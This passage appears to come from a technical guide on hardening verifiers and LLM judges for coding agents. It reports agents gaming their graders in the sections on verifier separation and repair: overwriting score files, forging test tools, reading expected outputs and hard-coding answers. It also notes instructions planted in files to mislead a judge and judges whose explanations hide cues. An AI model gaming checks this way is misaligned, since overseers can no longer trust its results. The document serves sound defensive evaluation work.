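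Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measured how much more likely the model was to produce its rubric-guided answers when it could see the rubric than when it could not. In all four runs, this gap was smallest near the point where the panel's scores peaked. The result is consistent with the theorem by Moya and colleagues, which rules out only a method guaranteed to work for every possible pattern of verifier errors. A signal can still work on a particular kind of task, but four runs are too few to show how widely this one works.

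### Choices and their costs

A developer can reduce what verdicts reveal in several ways, each of which makes honest work harder or the evaluation more expensive.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail verdicts | At most 1 bit per submission | An honest agent cannot tell what failed or whether it is getting closer |
| Scores only for clear improvements | Lucky fluctuations stay hidden | Small real improvements stay hidden too |
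| A limit on submissions | A cap on the total information | Fewer chances to find and fix a mistake |
| Fresh tests each time | Earlier verdicts reveal nothing specific about the new questions | Someone must write and check new questions |
| Separate development and final tests | Detailed feedback without exposing the final test | Fewer cases in each test |

Detailed feedback shows an honest agent what to fix. *EdgeBench* argues that without it, an agent has to guess what the evaluation rewards. Its team kept feedback detailed where it could, but combined results that might reveal hidden values, and set submission limits and waiting times. Bertran and colleagues' agents did no worse with one-bit feedback, but they could diagnose their own mistakes on labelled training data. An ABS agent told only "fail" might never discover that its patch mishandles an empty string.

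Fresh tests are expensive, but many people can share one if they all take it at the same time. Buchsbaum and colleagues note that the SAT, an American college entrance exam, needed only seven versions for 1.8 million candidates in 2017. They also prove that a noisy pass/fail rule lets n test cases evaluate roughly n² models. But by their formula, a 90% guarantee requires about six million test cases, even if it covers only models at least 10 points from the pass mark.

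Separate development and final tests preserve most of the value of feedback if the final test is large enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent system that receives details only about its development cases. In its largest trial, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 development cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, though the paper treats the result as good evidence of real improvement. Its other held-out sets had four to eight cases, too few to detect anything but gross failure.

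The final test must also be hard to predict. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally named the setting reserved for the final test, and some models wrote special code for it. Those programs passed, so the final test missed the behaviour it was meant to catch. After Gallego removed the setting names from the descriptions, none of the programs contained special code for those settings.

For ABS, the developer could give the agent a set of development tests with full error messages, and keep a larger final suite with different strings and step sizes. If the development tests count towards the reported score, the messages should leave out the expected values. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this after an agent copied the answers from its failure reports into its code. Only the developer sees the result of the final suite. But a developer who changes the agent's prompt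 because of that result and reruns the same suite starts to pass information about the suite to the agent, and will need new final tests after enough rounds.

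## Separating the verifier from the generator

Limits on feedback only help if the verdicts are the agent's only source of information about the hidden tests. An agent that shares a computer with its grader may have other sources, as BenchJack's exploits showed. The developer therefore has to put the verifier where the agent can't reach it and control what passes between them.

### Building the boundary

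The first step is to grade in a fresh environment. The ABS agent works in one container. After it stops, the developer starts a second container from a clean copy that the agent has never touched, and runs the hidden tests there. Programs that the agent left running in the first container do not carry over to the second. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, do this for 69 long programming tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps and a separate verifier for every step.

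Next, the developer lists exactly which outputs may pass from the generator to the verifier. For ABS, these are the interpreter's source files, but not the project's tests, build tools or installed libraries, because the agent may have changed its copies of them. Dan and colleagues' clean container exposed forged libraries because it did not use the agent's copies.

The developer then rebuilds the interpreter from source, since a compiled program may not match its source code. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, an interpreter for the Lua language, the copying step leaves out all compiled files, so the verifier has to compile the agent's source code itself.

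Privileged material must also stay out of the agent's environment. The hidden expressions and stored values such as "ace" should exist only in the grading container. Zeng and colleagues also block all network access, except to the model that runs the agent, in 56 of the 69 tasks to keep published solutions out of reach.

Finally, the developer treats everything that crosses into the grading container as untrusted. That container has to run the patched interpreter, which brings the agent's code close to the tests again. The interpreter should therefore receive one input at a time and run under an account that can't read the stored values or write the score. The separate comparison program decides the result after the interpreter has stopped, and a missing result counts as a failure. Zeng and colleagues give a score of zero if the build fails, fewer tests run than expected or grading takes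 too long.

They attacked their own verifiers during development and added a check for every attack that worked:

| What the submitted code did | Effect on the early verifier | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote the file that held the score | Passed the step | The score travels through a channel the agent's code can't write to |
| Supplied its own version of a test tool | Passed the step | The verifier's own version loads first |
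| Read the expected outputs | Passed 62 of 133 cases | The code runs without the right to read them |
| Ran a hidden copy of the official program it was supposed to replace | Passed the step | The verifier scans every file, including compressed ones |
| Stored results and returned them for repeated inputs | Ran 194 times as fast as the original; the reference solution managed 38 | Inputs change on every timed call |

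In each case the submitted code did the damage while the verifier was building or running it, so a separate container would not have been enough. Zeng and colleagues give these as examples and don't report how often such attacks succeed against the finished verifiers.

### Attack and repair

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026) measures how much cheating remains possible when agents can't see the verifiers' code. It audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work through a command line. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tried to pass the tasks without doing the work. They passed in 4,848 runs, and an LLM judge classed 75% of these as hacks. The hacks showed that 409 tasks, or 22%, were exploitable. The researchers checked 49 of these tasks by hand and confirmed that all were exploitable. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely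 used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks were exploitable. The true shares may be higher, since three models with limited attempts will have missed some exploits.

Many tasks had several weaknesses. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it using empty software packages, a dummy process, or a fake program that printed the expected text, so blocking one of these methods would have left the other two.

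The researchers automated the separation. A script runs the reference solution in a disposable container and records which files change. These files and the ones the tests refer to form the first list of outputs that may pass to the verifier. The list is deliberately broad and often includes the whole working folder. A model then tries to solve the separated task with the reference solution as a guide, and the researchers drop the task if the model fails.

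Two agents, an attacker and a fixer, then take turns. The attacker reads the verifier's code and the list of outputs, and gets three tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer can change the agent's environment, the verifier or the list. On most tasks, both run on GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than those that later test the result.

Every repair must meet three conditions. A reviewer model rejects repairs that weaken the checks, hide the tests or change what the task requires. All stored legitimate solutions must still pass. A new agent must then solve the task from the original instructions, without seeing the verifier's code or the reference solution. The attacker then attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

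The last gate can catch a fault that the stored solutions miss. In one image classifier task, a repair shortened the list of outputs, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. The new agent's solution failed because it needed a file that was no longer on the list. The fixer put the file back and kept the other new checks.

### How much secrecy is worth

The researchers tested the results with stronger models, which made three attempts at each task. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as shares of all attempts:

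| | Original | After separation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, verifier's code hidden | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack success rate, code hidden but known exploits supplied | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack success rate, verifier's code supplied | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Legitimate attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation more than halved the attack success rate when the code was hidden, but it did little to stop an attacker who could read the code. Most of the tasks were still exploitable, but an attacker who couldn't read the code didn't know where to look. After separation, the list of known exploits even seems to have distracted the attacker, probably because many of them depended on altering tools that the agent and the verifier used to share.

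Repair helped in both cases, but the gap between 12.1% and 63.1% is still very large. With access to the code, Opus 5 got past 71.6% of the repaired verifiers at least once in three attempts. A developer who quotes only the 12.1% is assuming the code will stay secret. That is a poor assumption for a public benchmark, and the researchers plan to publish the repaired verifiers.

Keeping the verifier's code away from the agent is still worthwhile, since it takes little effort and stops many attacks, but a verifier that remains secure when the agent can read its code is much better. Houlamy and colleagues' rule, under which only the expected answers and the random seed need to stay secret, is a good target because a developer can replace a leaked seed in minutes, while replacing a verifier's logic takes much longer.

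Hiding a verifier's code from one's own testers is a mistake. When the researchers withheld it from the attacker in the repair loop, Opus 5 still got past the final verifiers in 91.2% of attempts when given the code. The rate was 92.8% without separation and 86.6% with a frozen list of outputs.

One Terminal Bench task, involving a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why repair takes several rounds. After separation, the verifier still accepted the agent's copies of the tests. The fixer limited the transfer to one source file and supplied its own tests. The attacker then disabled the function that compared results, and later disabled its replacement. After that, it made up answers for the test cases and stopped the tests early. Each attack led to another repair, until Opus 5 failed in all three attempts, even with the code.

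For comparison, the researchers collected attacks on the separated verifiers first and then made a single repair. With the same gates in place and the code supplied, Opus 5 succeeded in 83.3% of attempts after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. The loop was cheap, at about $1.45 per task, but it cost about six times as much as the single repair, so some of its advantage may come from the extra spending.

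Without the three gates, attack success fell a little further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of legitimate attempts passed. A verifier can always become harder to fool by rejecting more legitimate attempts, so judging one requires both rates.

The results on two other benchmarks were less favourable. On 155 tasks from SETA, a large set of automatically generated tasks, Opus 5 still succeeded in 74.2% of attempts with the code. Legitimate pass rates also fell, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. KernelBench tasks require faster programs for graphics chips, so the verifier has to run each submission to time it. After repair, all of Opus 5's attacks without the code failed on KernelBench, but 81.1% of those with the code succeeded. The loop had classified one of these tasks as robust after three failed attacks, and Opus 5 then found another way to make the program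 look faster than it was.

The 102 Terminal Bench tasks are also not typical, because the researchers chose ones that Luna could both solve and exploit. The figures are therefore better evidence of each defence's effect than of how exploitable benchmarks are in general. For ABS, they suggest having an attacker with the full grading code try to exploit the verifier before the first real patch arrives.

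### A barrier while writing the verifier

A verifier can also be compromised before any agent attempts the task, if its author knows too much about one particular solution. In *CUA-GYM* (May 2026), Wang, Lu and colleagues tried to prevent this in 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate ordinary software through its screen. A typical task is to highlight every cell in a spreadsheet column that falls below the column's average. For each task, their pipeline builds a starting state, a reward program that scores the result, and a correctly finished state for testing the reward program.

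A single agent could write all of these. But its reward program would then tend to check whether someone had repeated its own steps, and might reject a correct spreadsheet made in another way. Wang, Lu and colleagues therefore use two agents, which work in separate processes and folders. A builder writes the scripts that produce the two states, and a reward writer may not see those scripts:

| Resource | Builder | Reward writer |
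|---|---|---|
| Task instruction and context | Read | Read |
| Guide to the application | Read | Read |
| Scripts that produce the starting and finished states | Write | No access |
| Builder's working folder | Full access | No access |
| The two resulting states, through a restricted interface | Read | Read |
| Files on the two machines | Write | No direct access |
| Reward program | No access | Write |
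| Review with verdict and feedback | Read | Write |

This barrier hides how the builder reached the finished state but not the state itself, so a reward program could still be fitted too closely to one correct result. The paper is inconsistent about whether the reward writer sees that state, because its pseudocode provides only the instruction, context and guide. Both agents also read the same guide, which contains templates for the builder's scripts and for the reward program, so one mistake in it could affect both. The written feedback can include free-text advice, which might also reveal to the builder what the reward program checks for.

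A third agent accepts a task only if both of the builder's scripts run, the reward program gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished state, and a scan finds none of six forbidden patterns in the reward program:

- It marks a check as passed without computing anything.
- It gives a flag a fixed value and later awards points for it, with no test in between.
- A function returns a success score without inspecting the result.
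- It awards points just because a file exists.
- It runs an outside program, whose answer may be easy to fake.
- A comment claims that the code checks something, but the code doesn't.

The scan combines text search with an analysis of the code's structure. It can catch an empty check, but Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it will pass a real check that is too loose. Later filters, which used votes by several LLMs and trial runs by a strong agent, removed about 12% of the tasks that had met all the conditions. Some of the removed tasks had faulty rewards, while others were ambiguous, impossible or too easy.

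Training on these tasks raised the scores of two models on OSWorld-Verified, a separate benchmark of computer use, from 54.5% to 62.1% and from 62.2% to 72.6%. The researchers treat the steady training curves as a sign that the rewards were hard to exploit. But they ran no comparison with rewards written without the barrier, so the experiments do not separate its effect from that of the scan and filters.

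The barrier takes so little effort to set up that it is worth copying anyway. For ABS, one agent could write the hidden tests from the task description while another writes the reference patch. The tests should fail on the original interpreter and pass on the patched one.

### Proof checking in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a finished proof. The theorem and the kernel's code can both be public, because knowing them does not help anyone pass off a false proof. The risk comes from the software around the kernel. A Lean file can run arbitrary code as it compiles. It can also change what the notation in a theorem means, so that the file proves a different theorem from the one a reader sees.

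The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It describes four checks of increasing strength. Tick marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted a proof, but they can miss gaps in earlier results that the proof uses. Listing the proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proof, reveals those gaps. The lean4checker tool rechecks the stored proofs with the kernel, which catches theorems added without a kernel check. None of these three checks is safe against a file that attacks the computer during compilation.

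For that case the reference recommends *Comparator*, a tool from the Lean FRO, which leads Lean's development. The developer writes a trusted file with the theorem but no proof. The generator submits a second file that repeats the theorem and proves it. Comparator compiles both in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change, and exports the results as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof.

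Comparator takes only a proof from the submission. It rejects changed statements, altered definitions and extra axioms, and it ignores any message saying that the proof succeeded. It also avoids loading Lean's compiled files directly, because a malformed file could be used to attack the checker.

These guarantees hold only if the submission cannot escape the sandbox and nobody has compiled it on the same machine beforehand, since doing so could have altered the trusted file. The recommended command already includes a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox. The developer can also add a second, independently written kernel, so that a false proof would have to exploit bugs in both.

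*SafeVerify* makes a similar comparison but starts from files that the user has already compiled, so its documentation suggests compiling them in a sandbox. In an online discussion, Böving, Rute and Wieser (2025) noted that SafeVerify trusts any files the submission imports, and that such tools sometimes reject correct proofs over trivial differences. Other checkers give up some protection for speed or convenience. A sufficiently creative adversary can fool AXLE's *verify proof*, according to its documentation, which refers users with untrusted code to isolated checkers. *LeanParanoia* works without a trusted statement, so it can't guarantee that a proof is sound.

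Even Comparator can't check whether the trusted file expresses what its author meant. The problem is worse when the generator has to fill in a definition. If the generator is asked to state whether a conjecture is true, it could define its answer as the conjecture itself and then prove the two equivalent. Comparator would accept this, so its documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a submission supplies definitions.

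An ABS patch can't have the same protection, because passing a few dozen hidden tests doesn't prove that it is correct. But the developer can still accept as little as possible from the submission and recompute the rest, as Lean does.

### Trusted hardware for confidential material

The verifiers described so far can all read the submission, but a customer may want to know whether a company's secret code implements a published design. Signed oracle answers and zero-knowledge proofs suit claims that a fixed procedure can check, whereas answering this question requires judgment.

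In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) proposes running an LLM judge in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine. The customer sends questions, the judge reads the company's files, and a filter allows only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, too few to extract a 256-bit key. Four sessions would be enough, so the company also has to limit the number of sessions. Even 80 bits can reveal a lot about which methods the company uses. The limit also doesn't cover what the customer might infer from response times. Rowstron suggests making these constant but did not implement this.

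Both sides need to know that the agreed program is running. In a process called attestation, the processor computes a hash of the program as it starts and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone can compare this hash with that of the published program. The signed statement also includes the program's public key, so the customer can tell that later answers come from the same program.

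Attestation does not show that the program is well designed or that its verdicts are right. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, list five requirements for sharing sensitive information, which help to separate what this design provides from what it leaves open:

| Requirement | What Rowstron's design provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
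| Input privacy: others can process data without seeing it | The judge runs in protected hardware | If it calls an outside model, that model's provider sees some of the data |
| Output privacy: the answers don't reveal more than intended | Four possible answers and a limit on questions | Even a few answers can reveal something important |
| Input verification: the data comes from a trusted source | Hashes fix the files before the audit starts | The company chooses the files, which may not be the ones it really uses |
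| Output verification: the processing took place as agreed | Attestation and a signed record of the session | The judge may misread the code |
| Flow governance: nobody can change the rules alone | Published code and signed limits | Someone still has to decide how many sessions to allow |

Using an outside model also weakens the attestation, because the hash covers the program that sends the request but not the model that answers it. Rowstron's alternative is to run a small open-weight model inside the protected hardware. This keeps the data inside the hardware, but the smaller model has weaker judgment, and the company could test text on its own copy until it found some that misled the model.

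The main unsolved problem is that the judge has to read the company's files, and any of them may contain instructions aimed at it. In Rowstron's design, the company and the judge's program both sign a record that includes a hash of every file the judge reads, and the company can't change a file during the audit without being noticed. Rowstron does not claim that this prevents the attack. A company that cheats may still get a favourable verdict, but it leaves evidence that could be used against it later. This is a reasonable deterrent between parties to a contract, but it would be much weaker against an AI agent that is trying to pass a test and has nothing to lose by being caught.

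Rowstron tried the design on the public code of 21 computer science papers, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the outside model. When the customer's side received the wrong paper, the system always correctly answered that the code did not implement it. But 18 of the 63 answers to three broader questions about the code's quality and cryptography also changed, even though the code was the same. The computer had no suitable trusted hardware, so Rowstron emulated the protected environment and the attestation. The experiment therefore tests the judge but not the hardware protection.

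## Auditing what the verifier can really reach

A developer can specify a fresh container, a short list of transferred files and a judge with no network access, yet run a setup that doesn't match the specification. The fixes left behind in SWE-bench Multilingual's containers were one example. Schröder (2026) had to withdraw the first run of a coding agent in *The Frontier Must Grow* because nothing restricted which files the agent's shell could open. The agent's tool for looking up context could also open any readable file.

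A set-up that matches its access rule at first can also stop matching it later, for example when someone adds a field to a log that the judge reads, mounts a shared folder to save time, or installs an update that changes a default setting. The judge still returns verdicts after such a change, so nobody has a reason to check its access.

### Cues that judges don't mention

An LLM judge's written reasons may not reveal what influenced its choice. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge saw two texts, chose the better one and explained why. The researchers used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They added invented labels about who wrote each text or when, then swapped the labels and changed nothing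 else.

GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and in 42% when the labels were swapped. It chose the first answer in 62% of pairs when that answer was labeled as an expert's and the other as being from an unknown source, and in 44% when those labels were swapped. Gemini preferred the first story in 83% of pairs when that story was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by an LLM, and in 61% after the swap. None of the explanations mentioned a label.

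These are net differences. A fall from 72% to 42% means at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026) reported a larger experiment with six judges, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen3-235B, and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The judges' choices shifted by an average of about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench, but they mentioned the labels in only about 10% and 2% of their explanations, respectively. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points with the date label, which it never mentioned.

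The explanations could also overstate a label's influence. The ethnicity label appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's ELI5 explanations, but swapping it moved the model's choices by only 3 points. Someone auditing these judges by reading their explanations would have missed the large effect of dates and reported an effect of ethnicity that barely existed.

Neither experiment repeated identical prompts to measure how much the verdicts vary between runs. Gender labels shifted choices by up to 6 points in no consistent direction, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Small effects, such as Gemini's 4-point preference for newer stories, therefore mean little, but shifts of 30 or 71 points are far too large to be noise. All these judges are older models, and a current model may react less.

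The researchers put the labels directly into the prompt, so they measured how a leak would affect the verdicts. They did not test whether a name or date reaches the judge in a real system. To test this, an auditor has to change the information where the system normally stores it and then run the real pipeline.

### The audit, step by step

#### List effective access

The auditor starts inside the verifier, using its normal account, container and tools, and records everything the verifier can read, write, run or contact. Reading the configuration files isn't enough, because they may contain the mistake. Schröder's tests instead try to open the hidden tests, the machine's stored passwords and the files of other attempts, both directly and through links and other programs. Each try should end in a permission error.

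For an LLM judge, the most important item to audit is the complete input the model receives, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, file names and anything carried over from an earlier conversation. If the ABS patch arrives in a file called "claude-attempt-3", the file name reveals the agent's name to the judge even though the prompt omits it.

The auditor then compares the list with the access matrix. Any extra item is an access leak, even if it hasn't affected a verdict. Missing items also matter, because a judge that doesn't receive the task's constraints can do serious damage.

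#### Plant marked strings

Next, the auditor puts a meaningless string in each place the rule bars the verifier from reading, such as the reference patch, the reasoning trace and the record of earlier verdicts. After the verifier has run some ordinary checks, a program searches for these strings in everything it received or produced. Each place has a different string, so the auditor can tell where a leak began. The auditor can test the generator the same way, by putting strings in the hidden tests and searching the generator's records for them.

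A planted string of random characters can disappear if a component summarises the text before passing it on. The auditor can also plant a distinctive false statement, such as a claim that the agent tried its patch on 417 strings, which a summary is more likely to preserve.

#### Run paired tests

A marked string can show that information reached the verifier, but not that it affected the verdict. To test for an effect, the auditor runs the same check twice and changes only one closed item. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026) did this with AI tutors that hold a private answer key. Replacing the key with a wrong one changed many of the tutors' final outputs, so those outputs depended on the key. A correct answer alone would not have shown whether the tutor got it from the key.

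For the ABS judge, the pairs might be:

| Item closed to the judge | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name | A leading model | An unknown one |
| Reasoning trace | The original | One that claims every test passed |
| Reference patch | One correct patch | Another that works differently |
| Earlier verdict | Pass | Fail |
| Use of the verdict | A routine check | A decision to retrain the agent |

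Strong contrasts like these are easier to detect than subtle ones. The test also needs borderline patches, because a patch that plainly works will probably pass whatever name is attached to it.

#### Ask the verifier to guess

The auditor can ask the judge, in a session whose results don't count, which agent wrote a patch or what the previous verdict was. With four possible agents and 100 patches, random guessing would name the right agent about 25 times, and 40 correct answers would be about 3.5 standard errors above that.

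A good score doesn't prove an access leak, since the judge may recognise an agent's style from the patch. To allow for this, the auditor can give the same patches to a fresh copy of the judge that has only the permitted material. If the judge does clearly better than the copy, it has another source of information.

A bad score is also ambiguous, because a model may answer wrongly either because it doesn't know the answer or because it is hiding that it does. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) points this out and describes a method that checks the model's internal activations, rather than its answers, for signs of recognition. The method works on models that nobody has trained to evade it. Most developers who use a judge through a company's interface can't see those activations, so for them the guessing test can raise suspicion that the judge has the knowledge but can't rule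 it out.

#### Search the logs for exposure

The earlier steps test a copy of the system under controlled conditions, while logs record what happened in real runs. Schröder's exposure audit checks the records of a coding agent that has to repair a project after the relevant tests have been moved out of the agent's copy. An attempt fails the audit if a command names a hidden file or a forbidden string, or if any output repeats 12 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden material.

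In one round, a model with 27 billion parameters attempted 370 tasks in eight projects, and 152 attempts passed the hidden tests. The audit removed 52 of those. An attempt failed the audit if it named a path outside the project folder, even if the sandbox refused access or the file didn't exist, so not all 52 were necessarily leaks. Schröder relies mainly on the sandbox to prevent access and uses the audit as a backup. The strict rule avoids having to interpret each case, but it probably discards a lot of honest work.

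Dropping exposed attempts can distort a comparison. In one case, a new model solved 15 of 46 tasks and the old one solved 21, but 19 of the new model's attempts were exposed, compared with 9 of the old model's. With those attempts left out, the new model appeared ahead, by five wins to three. Schröder's test for releasing a model now also counts every exposed attempt as a failure and requires the new model to solve at least as many tasks as the old one.

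Logs can have gaps. In the run that Schröder withdrew, the software shortened the agent's history when it grew too long. The agent made 61 or 62 tool calls in each of five attempts, but the saved records contained between 4 and 42. An auditor who found nothing in those records would have learned little, so it is worth comparing the number of recorded actions with an independent count.

#### Plant a known leak

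Finally, the auditor deliberately creates a leak in a copy of the system and repeats the audit there. If the audit misses the leak, a clean result is little evidence that the real system has no leaks.

*CleanScore* (2026) tested an audit that looks for signs that a model has trained on a benchmark's questions. It trained two small models on data containing half of 120 test questions, either as exact copies or as paraphrases, with ten training runs for each condition. The audit clearly detected the exact copies in one model. In the other, the estimated effect was larger but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The audit did not detect the paraphrases in either model, so a clean result is not evidence that the training data contained no paraphrased questions.

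For ABS, the auditor could put the agent's name in the judge's prompt. The search for marked strings should find the name every time. The paired test may still show no change, either because the name doesn't affect this judge or because the test is too small to detect an effect. Planting a stronger cue, such as a note with the correct verdict, helps distinguish these explanations.

### Noninterference

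The paired tests check a property that security researchers call noninterference. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in 1982 for computer systems with several groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can see. For a verifier, it means that changing forbidden inputs must not change the verdict:

V(x, h) = V(x, h′) for every x, h and h′

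Here V is the verdict, x is everything the verifier may use, and h and h′ are two versions of the information it may not use. Xu's requirement that extra text should not change the verdict on a video is an example of this.

The definition covers influence as well as copying. Suppose no judge is shown the agent's name, but a scheduling program sends one company's patches to a more lenient judge. No marked string would appear in any prompt, but swapping the agents' names would change some verdicts.

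*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programs for graphics chips. Some tasks require the generator to write its own matrix multiplication instead of calling a standard library. Comparing outputs can't verify this, because both methods give the same numbers. The audit therefore replaces the result of a suspicious library call with random noise and runs the program again. If the final output changes, the program depended on that call. This test contributed to 307 of the 313 cases in which the audit found forbidden library use.

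#### Counting pairs for a deterministic verifier

An auditor can't try every x, h and h′, but can estimate how often a swap changes the verdict. Suppose a deterministic test suite grades 300 randomly chosen patches twice, with a different agent name each time, and no verdict changes. If the swap changed the verdict on 1% of patches, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

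If n pairs show no change, the upper limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 pairs. The limit applies to patches like the ones in the sample and to the names the auditor tried. It doesn't cover a patch that an attacker designs to behave differently.

### When identical runs disagree

LLM judges often give different verdicts on the same input, so a changed verdict after a swap isn't enough to show interference. Schröder ran one model three times on the same 46 long, multi-step coding tasks, with the model always choosing the most probable next token, and any two runs disagreed on 9 to 12 tasks. In a simpler exam of 889 short questions, two runs under fixed conditions agreed on every question.

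The comparison can also introduce false differences. Two of Schröder's early tests compared the server's complete replies, which included random identification numbers, so identical answers looked different. An auditor should extract the verdict from each reply before comparing them.

For a judge that can give different verdicts on identical inputs, noninterference means the probability of each verdict stays the same when the forbidden input changes. The auditor measures how often verdicts change across repeated runs on the same inputs, and then how often they change after swapping the forbidden input.

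Suppose 500 ABS patches go through the judge twice with identical inputs, and 4% of the verdicts change. Another 500 go through twice with different agent names, and 9% change. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 500 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 500) ≈ 0.0155,

or about 1.6 percentage points. The difference of 5 points is therefore about 3.2 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 2 to 8 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 800 audits. The name almost certainly affects the verdict.

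The same 5-point difference would be much weaker evidence for a noisier judge. If 24% of verdicts changed on identical reruns, roughly as in Schröder's coding tasks, and 29% changed after the swap, the difference would be 1.8 standard errors. The auditor would need more pairs, or could average several verdicts on each patch.

#### What the change rate can miss

A name can affect the judge's verdicts while hardly altering the change rate. If the judge passes a patch with probability p under one name and q under the other, two runs with different names disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the same name disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the name. The different-name rate exceeds the average of the two same-name rates by (p − q)², which is only 0.01 when p and q differ by 0.1.

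If a name lowers every patch's chance of passing by 5 points, the pass rate falls by the full 5 points, but the change rate rises by only 0.25 points, too little to detect with 500 pairs. A name that helps half the patches and harms the other half may change many verdicts while leaving the pass rate the same. It makes sense to compare both rates, and to do identical reruns under both names in case one of them makes the judge more erratic.

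Similar patches also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Schröder's 889 questions came from only 25 templates. In the last of three training rounds, a test that treated the questions as independent found a significant gain in all four training runs. When the analysis grouped the questions by template, the 95% interval excluded zero in only one run. An audit with 500 patches for five tasks has much the same problem.

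If an auditor tests five closed items, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%, assuming the tests are independent. The auditor can control this risk by fixing the list of tests in advance and rerunning any positive test on new patches.

### More verdicts than pass and fail

Some tests will crash, time out or lack the tools they need. If the audit can return only pass or fail, these cases tend to end up as passes. *KernelAudit* records a check as "inconclusive" when a condition for a fair test isn't met, for example because a program can't be run twice in a comparable way, and as "unsupported" when the audit lacks the necessary capability. Neither result counts as a pass or cancels a violation found by another check. A failure of the audit's own tools can't count as a violation.

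Of the 716 programs that Li and colleagues audited, 172 passed, 397 failed and 147 remained unresolved. Human reviewers looked at 19 of the unresolved programs and found defects in eight. In one task, the correct output was always zero, and the submitted program returned a stored zero. The audit did not pass it because matching a zero is weak evidence that a program works. When a reviewer started a new copy of the program, it returned no result.

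Failed audits also call for some caution, because the audit passed only about 63% of the programs that the reviewers considered clean. This was partly because it applied a stricter interpretation of the tasks, which ruled out some library calls that the reviewers accepted. A single written rule used for both the audit and the review would have prevented many of these disagreements.

Li and colleagues also planted violations to test their checks. Of 60 programs that called a forbidden library, the check for library use caught 52 and the check for correct outputs caught another four. The checks also caught two programs that tampered with the clock. A check for work hidden from the timer missed its only planted case, so the researchers used it only to withhold certificates, never to declare violations. The audit found no timing violations in the 716 programs, but Li and colleagues warn that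 the missed case limits what this shows.

#### When no change proves little

A test can also run perfectly and still be unable to detect a problem. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, studied a simulated investment agent made of several components, none of them a language model. Replacing the agent's poor estimates of market conditions with perfect knowledge made no clear difference to its results. However, the next component discarded more than two thirds of the difference between good markets and crises, so better information could hardly have reached the final decision. The result therefore doesn't show that the estimates were unimportant. Alzahrani classes such a result as "unresolved", meaning that it calls for more evidence and doesn't rule out a problem.

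Swapping names in the ABS check could fail in the same way. A cache might return the verdict from the first run, or the software might cut the name out of a prompt that is too long. In either case, an unchanged verdict wouldn't show that the judge would ignore the name next time. A planted leak in the same position would reveal the problem, because it would have no effect either.

Good results don't show that a check took place. When Alzahrani bypassed the component that was supposed to approve each set of market scenarios, the agent's results did not visibly change. An auditor should confirm from the logs that the verifier ran.

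The labels aren't standard, so an audit report has to define the ones it uses. In Alzahrani's scheme, "unsupported" means that the evidence contradicts a claim or that a condition for making it isn't met, whereas in *KernelAudit* it means that the tools can't perform the check.

### Six preconditions

In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) audited the verifiers of two benchmarks in which agents use everyday apps and office software. He took correct runs, added one mistake to each and checked whether the verifier detected it. A separate program inspected the stored data to confirm that the mistake had happened.

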